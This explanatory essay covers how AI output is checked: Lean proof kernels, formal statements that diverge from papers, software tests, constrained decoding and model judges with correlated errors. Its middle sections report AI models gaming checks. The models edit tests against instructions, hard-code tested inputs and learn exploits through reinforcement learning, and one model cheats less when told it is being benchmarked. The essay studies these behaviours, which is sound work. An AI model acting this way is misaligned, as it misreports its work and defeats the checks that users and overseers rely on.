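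The kernel can also have bugs, so f is not quite zero. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), traces the error to a missing check in the kernel, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the disproof as well, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed.

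Two independent checkers protect against accidental mistakes much better than one. The Collatz file got past both because it exploited both bugs at once, and an adversary who knows the two programs can try to do the same. So far the danger seems to come from people who look for such bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless explicitly asked to.

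The developers responded by proving the checkers correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent if ordinary set theory is. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a fault, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Someone who runs both still has to trust that set theory is consistent and that the two compilers don't share a fault.

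### Checking 17 million lines in a day

The new checkers soon had a large job. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which no one could read in a reasonable time. A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct on four grounds:

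- Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's own kernel, con-leche and con-ron.

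The checkers ran on an export that contained the proof but none of the code that produced it, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

Only the first of these grounds depends on human judgement about mathematics, and people had made that judgement in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis before there was a proof, so nobody could have quietly chosen an easier statement to suit what the model could prove.

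The axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, also need attention because a file can add new ones. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept this. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists only Lean's three standard axioms for Alpöge's theorems. These make equivalent statements equal, let a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and let it treat related objects as the same.

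### What the formal statement leaves open

Most AI-written proofs do not have such a well-prepared statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, which includes 0. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

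That mistake would be discovered, because the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that is true but too weak is harder to notice. If the statement covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved, the kernel would accept a short proof, and a careless reader might think the whole theorem had a formal proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the same paper. In the formula, f is close to zero when the question is whether the formal statement has a proof. But a pass on a different statement may be no evidence that the paper's main theorem is true.

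A valid formal proof does not show that the written proof is correct. When an AI system translates a paper into Lean, it can change the argument until the result compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. A reader can rely on the theorem as stated and checked in Lean, but has to judge the paper's reasoning separately.

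Checking the statement can be a big job. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement alone, and its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof goes through. If they had left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, because that would make the theorem easier to prove and the kernel would still accept the proof.

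### Errors in human proofs

Formal checking also exposes errors in proofs written by people. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents could not copy the published arguments unchanged because some contained mistakes. Most were small, such as typing errors, wrong table entries or missing assumptions, but in 34 cases the formal proof departed more seriously from the published record.

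The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) notes that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, avoided the problem by using a different argument. Specialists had relied on this work for decades, which suggests that f for human readers of long proofs is well above zero.

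Checking a very long proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

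### Tests that wrong programs pass

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It usually covers only a few of an unlimited number of possible cases, so f can be large.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how often tests accept wrong programs. They added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-4's programs passed the original tests 88.4% of the time and the enlarged set 76.2% of the time. If the enlarged set correctly identifies which programs work, 23.8% of the programs were wrong, and 12.2% were wrong but passed the original tests. The original tests therefore accepted about 51% of the wrong programs. Even so, 86% of the accepted programs were right, because GPT-4 was good at these problems.

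An incorrect program can pass its tests by accident, or because the model wrote it to fit them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the second behaviour in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, they altered a single expected output. For example, if the task was to square a number, a test might require 5 as the answer for 2. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. The instructions told the models to follow the written task, and to stop and report the problem if the tests were faulty.

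A correct program can't pass such tests, so p is zero and every program that passes is wrong. The pass rate therefore measures f directly, over up to ten submissions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real software projects. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter puzzles.

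Some models edited the tests against instructions, which is oracle poisoning by the model itself. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. Making the tests read-only stops the editing but not the special cases. Hiding the tests from the model brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks, presumably because tests also help a model that isn't cheating.

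Some models cheated far less often when they could flag a task for human attention and stop. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one.

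Newer models still cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5 on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Benchmarks could also understate how often the newest models cheat in ordinary use, if a forum user's tentative result holds up. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

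### Larger programs

Impossible tasks are artificial, and most wrong programs are written for tasks that can be done. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a file parser to an operating system. The agents could run visible tests, each of which covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. The specification required everything in the hidden tests, so a program that met it would pass both sets of tests.

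Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables or group rows, but it could not group the rows of a joined table, because the agent had written each feature separately.

The gap between visible and hidden scores tends to widen as the reference solution gets longer. The worst gap was 21 percentage points in tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points in those above 25,000 lines. The number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of features, so tests of single features cover less and less of what can go wrong.

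Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because they found that deliberate exploits were rare and an honest attempt that results in brittle code produces the same gap. This distinction may also explain why weaker models had larger gaps in their study, while more capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. Stronger models are better at finding tricks, which are the only way to succeed at an impossible task, but they have less need of them when the task is possible. The distinction matters less to someone who relies on the program, since it fails either way.

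### When the check becomes a target

So far f has been a fixed property of a test. It stops being fixed once something selects for passing.

One of the SpecBench tasks was to write a compiler for the C programming language. A search program generated many versions and kept developing those that scored best on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs, which the agent had obtained by running an existing compiler. The search selected the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

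Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure to the weights. When the reward is for passing tests, training makes passing answers more likely, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model initially solves 60% of tasks (p) and 5% of its wrong answers pass the tests (f). It passes 62% of the time, and 97% of its accepted answers are right. After training, it solves 80% of the tasks and passes the tests on the rest with a trick it has learned. Its pass rate is now 100%, but only 80% of its accepted answers are right, so a pass is less reliable evidence of a right answer than it was before training.

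Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. The models that padded their answers with true but irrelevant facts had similarly learned to exploit a fact checker.

Better tests sometimes help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, because the agent had a reason to make the features work together. But the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. More tests give the agent more targets to fit without making a hard program easier to write.

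Another option is to keep a second check out of training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a set-up in which small open models earn their reward from a lenient evaluator that they can exploit, while the researchers use a strict evaluator only for auditing. A growing gap between the two pass rates suggests that the models are gaming the lenient one. This works only if nobody uses the strict evaluator to choose among models or training runs, since that would make it a target too.

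A sound proof checker is a much safer training target because it accepts only valid proofs. If the statement is fixed, the model can pass more often only by finding more valid proofs. If the model also writes the statement, however, training can reward it for choosing statements that are easy to prove. Developers who train on proofs therefore need to take statements from another source, such as Mathlib, or have people read the ones the model writes.

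### Tasks without a tool

Many tasks have no equivalent of a test suite or proof checker. No program can establish whether a summary has left out the main point, or whether a research idea is worth a year of work. A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but too late to correct the answer. Even in programming, tests check what the code returns but can't establish whether another developer could maintain it.

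*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently, similarly limits its judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 to performance "on verifiable tasks". A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs a reliable score that is easy to compute. A tool that could check a model's answers in use could also have provided that score during training, so training tends to fix a model's behaviour least on the tasks that also lack an external check.

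A program can often check part of a task. It can look up the cases in a legal brief, compare the brief's quotations with the originals, and confirm that the packages used in a piece of code exist. In Mata's lawsuit, a program could have counted the days between the injury and the filing, but no tool could have settled the lawyers' disagreement about which time limit applied.

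## Constrained decoding: limiting which words can come next

Test suites and proof checkers evaluate an answer after the model has written it. Some rules are simple enough to enforce while the model is writing, so it never produces an answer that breaks them. In this technique, called constrained decoding, a separate program limits which words can come next, without changing the model's weights. Developers use it mostly when another program has to read the output, because a single missing bracket can make the whole output unreadable to that program.

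### Scores and masks

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j)

The system picks a token, either at random according to these probabilities or by taking the most likely one. It then adds the token to the text and repeats. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

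A mask sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those tokens get a probability of 0, and the probabilities of the rest scale up proportionally to sum to 1. Forbidding the first of the three tokens leaves the others with 73% and 27%. This works however high the forbidden token's score was, so no prompt can make the model produce that token.

The method needs the model's next-word probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that services such as OpenAI's did not provide these, so the method could not be used with them at the time. OpenAI now applies the constraint itself when a customer supplies a format.

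### From a rule to a mask

To limit output to a list of permitted words, the program can use a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Suppose the list contains the currency codes EUR, USD and UYU. The first letter must be E or U. After U, the next letter must be S or Y, and after US it must be D. The program allows the token that ends the output only after a complete code.

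*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds an automaton like this from a registry of more than 700,000 Python packages. In the paper's tests, it removed every invented package name. It restricts the model's choices only while the model is writing the package name in an installation command, since the rest of the answer needs ordinary words.

Automata also handle patterns such as dates, where each state records how many characters are already in place. But an automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth. JSON, a common format for exchanging data, allows lists inside lists inside lists. A context-free grammar can describe these because its rules can refer to themselves:

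value → number, or "[" value "]"

This permits 7, [7], 7 and so on. A parser, the program that applies the grammar, keeps a stack of open brackets, adding one at each "[" and removing one at each "]". The output can end only when the stack is empty.

These rules describe characters, but a token often contains several. Testing every token would be slow, because vocabularies can contain more than 100,000 of them. Many engines therefore store the vocabulary as a trie, a tree in which tokens that begin with the same characters share a branch. The engine checks the tree against the rule one character at a time. If the rule requires a digit, one test of the letter "a" eliminates "and", "answer" and every other token that starts with "a".

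Engines can also do much of this work before the model starts writing. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a method that does this preparation about 18 times faster than existing methods.

*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that matching tokens to characters badly can also reduce accuracy. For example, a model may nearly always write a closing quotation mark and a closing brace as one token. If the engine requires two separate tokens, the model has to produce a sequence it rarely saw in training.

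### One field, step by step

Suppose a program needs an invoice's due date in the form `{"due": "2026-12-05"}`. The rule for this format requires the field name `due`, a four-digit year, a month from 01 to 12 and a day from 01 to 31.

| Written so far | What the mask permits next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The fixed text `{"due": "`, in one or more tokens |
| `{"due": "` | Tokens that can start a date, such as `2` or `2026`, but not `December` |
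| `{"due": "2026` | `-`, or a longer token such as `-1` or `-12` |
| `{"due": "2026-1` | `0`, `1` or `2`, alone or with the hyphen that follows |
| `{"due": "2026-12-05` | `"`, or `"}` as a single token |
| `{"due": "2026-12-05"}` | Only the token that ends the output |

If the model's most likely token after the opening quotation mark is "December", the mask forces the model to write digits instead. The rule still allows 30 February. A larger automaton could exclude it, because there are only finitely many dates with four-digit years.

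The guarantee also depends on the engine applying the rule correctly. The company .txt, which sells constrained decoding software, looks for faults by comparing two engines. When one engine allows a token that the other rejects, the company lets the first engine finish the output and tests the result with a separate validator. In its example, one engine allows a slash after "2026" in a date field and the other doesn't.

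### Why masking differs from choosing among valid outputs

Sampling complete outputs until one passes a check preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs. Masking also produces only valid outputs, but it can change those probabilities.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Its continuation is valid 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

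| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid continuation | Both together | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% | 10% |

Among valid outputs, 0.9 / (0.9 + 9), or about 9%, start with A. Step-by-step masking leaves A at 90%, because the mask permits A as long as some valid continuation exists. After choosing A, the model has to produce a continuation it would otherwise have written only 1% of the time.

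Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, measured this effect in the model Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under the mask, 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model often started with 0 and the grammar then forced it to write four more zeros.

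The correction is to multiply each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would go on to complete the output validly:

corrected probability of a token ∝ p(token) × c(text so far + token)

Ordinary masking treats c as 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely. Computing c exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier attempts. ASAp starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes.

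In the example, suppose the token after A or B determines whether the output is valid. Once ASAp has drawn an output starting with A, it lowers A's weight from 0.9 to 0.009, because the mask removed 99% of the probability after A. B still has its full weight of 0.1, so A's share on the next draw is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. Once ASAp has also drawn an output starting with B, A's share reaches the correct 9%.

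### What the correction costs

Real outputs have far more branches, so ASAp learns much more slowly. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test files for the database program SQLite. After 100 samples, ASAp's outputs were further from the correct distribution than those of plain masking. Generating complete files and discarding the invalid ones didn't work well either, because only 2 of 500 were valid.

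Their own method starts from a masked output, keeps the text up to a random point and rewrites the rest under the mask. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on its probability under the model and the probability of generating it under the mask. In the simplest version, which rewrites everything, each output gets a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by its probability under masking. In the example, this is 0.009/0.9 = 0.01 for A and 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for B. The method always accepts a move from A to B, but accepts a move from B to A only 0.01/0.9, or about 1%, of the time. Over many rounds, A's share settles at 9%. Every intermediate version is valid, so a user can stop at any point, but the model has to generate more text in each round.

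Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small separate model in advance to estimate c from the parser's state and the candidate token. They train it on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, noting which are valid. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, plain masking took an average of 3.0 seconds per output, ASAp took 16.6 and the faster full version of the new method took 2.5. The KL divergence between its outputs and the correct distribution was also only a fifth to a quarter of that for masking. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking was the most accurate for one of them. With the full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output.

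This correction is learned, but the mask still applies afterwards, so a bad estimate can't produce an invalid output. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with reinforcement learning on complete outputs written under the mask. This can teach the model to avoid openings that lead to bad endings.

All the sampling corrections restore the model's own preferences among valid outputs, so they can't help if the model prefers a wrong one.

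### Masks that enforce types

Programming languages have rules that a grammar cannot express. In TypeScript, a popular language for web software, each value has a type, such as number or string (text), and each function accepts only certain types. A compiler checks these rules before the program runs. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that type errors caused about 94% of the compilation failures in code from six open models, and syntax errors caused the other 6%.

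They built an engine that enforces type rules as the model writes code. In one example, the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. The engine searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()` and permits its first characters. Without the engine, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but doesn't compile.

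The engine tests only the token the model draws, rather than calculating a full mask, and has the model draw again if that token fails. With the smallest model, the first draw was acceptable 99.4% of the time. The median time per program still rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other.

When models wrote new programs or translated them from Python, compilation errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations, relative to the original pass rates. For example, Qwen2.5 32B's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Most of its programs had compiled anyway, and a program that compiles can still be wrong. When models repaired programs that hadn't compiled, the pass rate rose by 37.0%.

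The engine covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used it only to rewrite those that failed to compile. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the constraint to every program from the start, and pass rates fell. Qwen2.5 32B passed the HumanEval tests 72.3% of the time with the constraint and 82.3% without it.

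In one case, a model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined further down. TypeScript allows this, but the engine blocks calls to functions that aren't yet defined. The model had already written `is`, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. The engine would have stopped 982 of the 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled, a false-alarm rate of 23%. When a check on a finished program raises a false alarm, it rejects the program and leaves a record, whereas a false alarm in a mask steers the model into writing something else.

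The two studies are compatible, and together they suggest running the compiler first and using an incomplete mask only for a retry. Training Qwen2.5 32B to suit the engine raised its score with the constraint to 77.6%, but the model still did better without a constraint.

Biagiola and colleagues also tested a complete syntax rule for TOML, a simple format for settings files. It raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It made no difference to the larger Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B, which rarely made syntax errors. They then forbade the optional space before the equals sign. This doesn't limit what a file can express, but it can force a model far from anything it normally writes. The largest model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Forbidding comments didn't cause a similar drop.

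### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started this dispute by reporting that models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally do more damage. Part of the evidence can be explained by the order of the output. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

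In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt disputed the evaluations on behalf of .txt, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Yuan and colleagues (2026) later found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, but Ray (2026) found that strict enforcement reduced accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points.

The most informative measurement is by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, because it separates the request for a format from the mask that enforces it. They tested ten models with four formats, using the same prompts with and without a mask. These are the averages for six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles:

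| | Outputs in a valid format | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by 4.2 points and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6, so better masks can recover only a small part of the loss. Writing the answer as free text first and converting it in a second step recovered most of it. This two-step method significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Letting the model reason privately before it answers also helped, though it worsened results in 11 comparisons.

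Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a specific format. But in *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. Fan's prompt required many fields, and much of the loss came from answers cut off at the length limit. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a difference of only 7 answers out of 133.

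The original claim was therefore too general, though formats can reduce accuracy. The loss is largest when a model has to work out a hard answer inside the format, and developers can avoid most of it by letting the model reason first. Putting the reasoning field before the answer field improves accuracy without a drawback.

### Valid and wrong

A mask guarantees that a finished output has the right form or belongs to the list. An output cut off by its length limit can still be invalid, which may be why some outputs above were invalid even though their format was enforced. The mask guarantees nothing else about the content. If an invoice is due on 5 December, a mask that enforces a date format would also allow 12 May.

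Output can be in a valid format and still not contain an answer. With a mask for XML, another data format, GPT-5.4 nano, one of the models that Lee and colleagues tested, lost 59 points of accuracy on maths problems. In the answer field, it wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did fine with a mask for JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had concentrated on that format.

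A mask can also hide an error that would otherwise have been obvious. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a program that reads receipts and is given a picture of an elephant. If the mask only lets the model fill in a shop, a date and a total, the model cannot reply that the picture is not a receipt, as it could when writing freely.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 invoices have no due date. Without a mask, the model writes "not stated" for 25 of them and invents a date for the other 5. The receiving program can't read "not stated", so it flags those 25. If the mask permits only dates, the model invents one for all 30, and undetected errors rise from 5 to 30. Adding "unknown" to the permitted values lets the model abstain, but it may still invent a date.

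Legal citations can go wrong in the same way. The invented *Varghese* citation, 925 F.3d 1339, has the right form, so a mask that checks only the form would accept it. A mask built from a list of real citations would block it, but the model would then have to finish with some other page number from volume 925. That citation would point to a real case, probably on a different subject. A later lookup would find that case, whereas looking up the citation the model wrote without a mask would have exposed the invention. When a wrong value does more harm than a missing one, checking the output afterwards can be better than masking it.

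Under distribution shift, the mask still guarantees valid outputs, but their quality can fall. If a supplier starts writing "30 days after delivery" on its invoices, the masked system will keep producing valid dates, but more of them will be wrong. Without the mask, a sudden rise in unreadable outputs would have alerted someone. A system can recover some of that warning by recording how much probability the mask removes at each step and sending the extreme cases to a person. Biagiola and colleagues found that the model assigned extremely low probability to constrained programs that ran out of time, so this signal would probably catch at least the worst failures.

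An adversary doesn't need to influence the model if they can change the rule, because whoever sets the constraint shapes the output.

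## When the checker is another model

A grammar can require a date, but it can't require a summary to be faithful to its source. Developers usually enforce rules like that by having a second model check the first one's output. Because the second model's verdicts are learned, the check has many of the weaknesses of an internal fix.

### Judges, classifiers and entailment models

A judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer. The prompt contains the answer and usually the question. It may also contain a list of criteria, the source documents, or a correct answer to compare against, called a reference. The judge then writes a verdict, often after some reasoning.

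A classifier is usually smaller and does one job, such as screening text for dangerous content. Developers train it on labelled examples to score each text, then choose a threshold for rejection. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, so it can test a claim against a source.

Developers can also apply a threshold to a judge's confidence, but this doesn't always help much. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges accepted 18% to 55% of wrong factual answers at the default threshold. For three of the four judges, the share of all answers accepted fell to 35% only at thresholds of 0.97 to 0.998. At those thresholds, most of the answers they rejected were ones they had rated as probably correct.

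### What a learned verdict inherits

A judge's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, like any other model's. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that compares two answers about COVID-19 and prefers the outdated one because it never learned the newer guidelines.

According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges fine-tuned on human ratings inherit the raters' biases, and judges may also favour answers with citations, even fabricated ones. An invented case like *Varghese* could therefore raise an answer's grade.

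Many judges are also too lenient. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models graded feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but were bad at catching incorrect feedback. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers they accepted. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 90% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

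A separate checker still has some advantages over more training. Developers can keep it fixed while they update the first model, and they can show it evidence that the first model never saw.

### Why independence matters

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong. If a second model acting as judge misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all answers are wrong and get through. If the judge shares the first model's misconceptions and misses 60% of its errors, that figure rises to 6%. Testing the judge on a different model's errors might not reveal the higher miss rate.

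The correlation between two models' errors, φ, connects these cases. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models always fail on the same questions. If the models' error rates are a and b, the share of questions on which both fail is:

ab + φ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose the judge and the model it checks each get 10% of questions wrong, and the judge accepts a wrong answer exactly when it would have got the question wrong itself. The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is then 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between the two models' errors. This share is 1% when φ is 0 and about 6% when φ is 0.56.

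A correlation of 0.56 is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this average correlation between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These were errors in grading rather than answering, so the correlation between a judge and the model it checks could be higher or lower.

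### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

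Kim and colleagues had models judge other models, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in one benchmark that all 37 tested models got wrong, and traced some of the agreement between models to flaws in the benchmark.

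Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a checker does when it compares a claim with a source. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and some questions were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to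 only 2.7 independent ones.

Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

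### Choosing a different model

The model that wrote an answer is often the worst choice to check it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more accurate a model's answers would become if it kept trying until a checker accepted one. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the answers it was grading, the more often it accepted wrong ones.

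Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where it can be easier to check an answer than to find one. Checking a completed Sudoku grid, for example, takes much less work than solving the puzzle. Checking the answer to a factual question takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it, so a second model without access to sources adds little.

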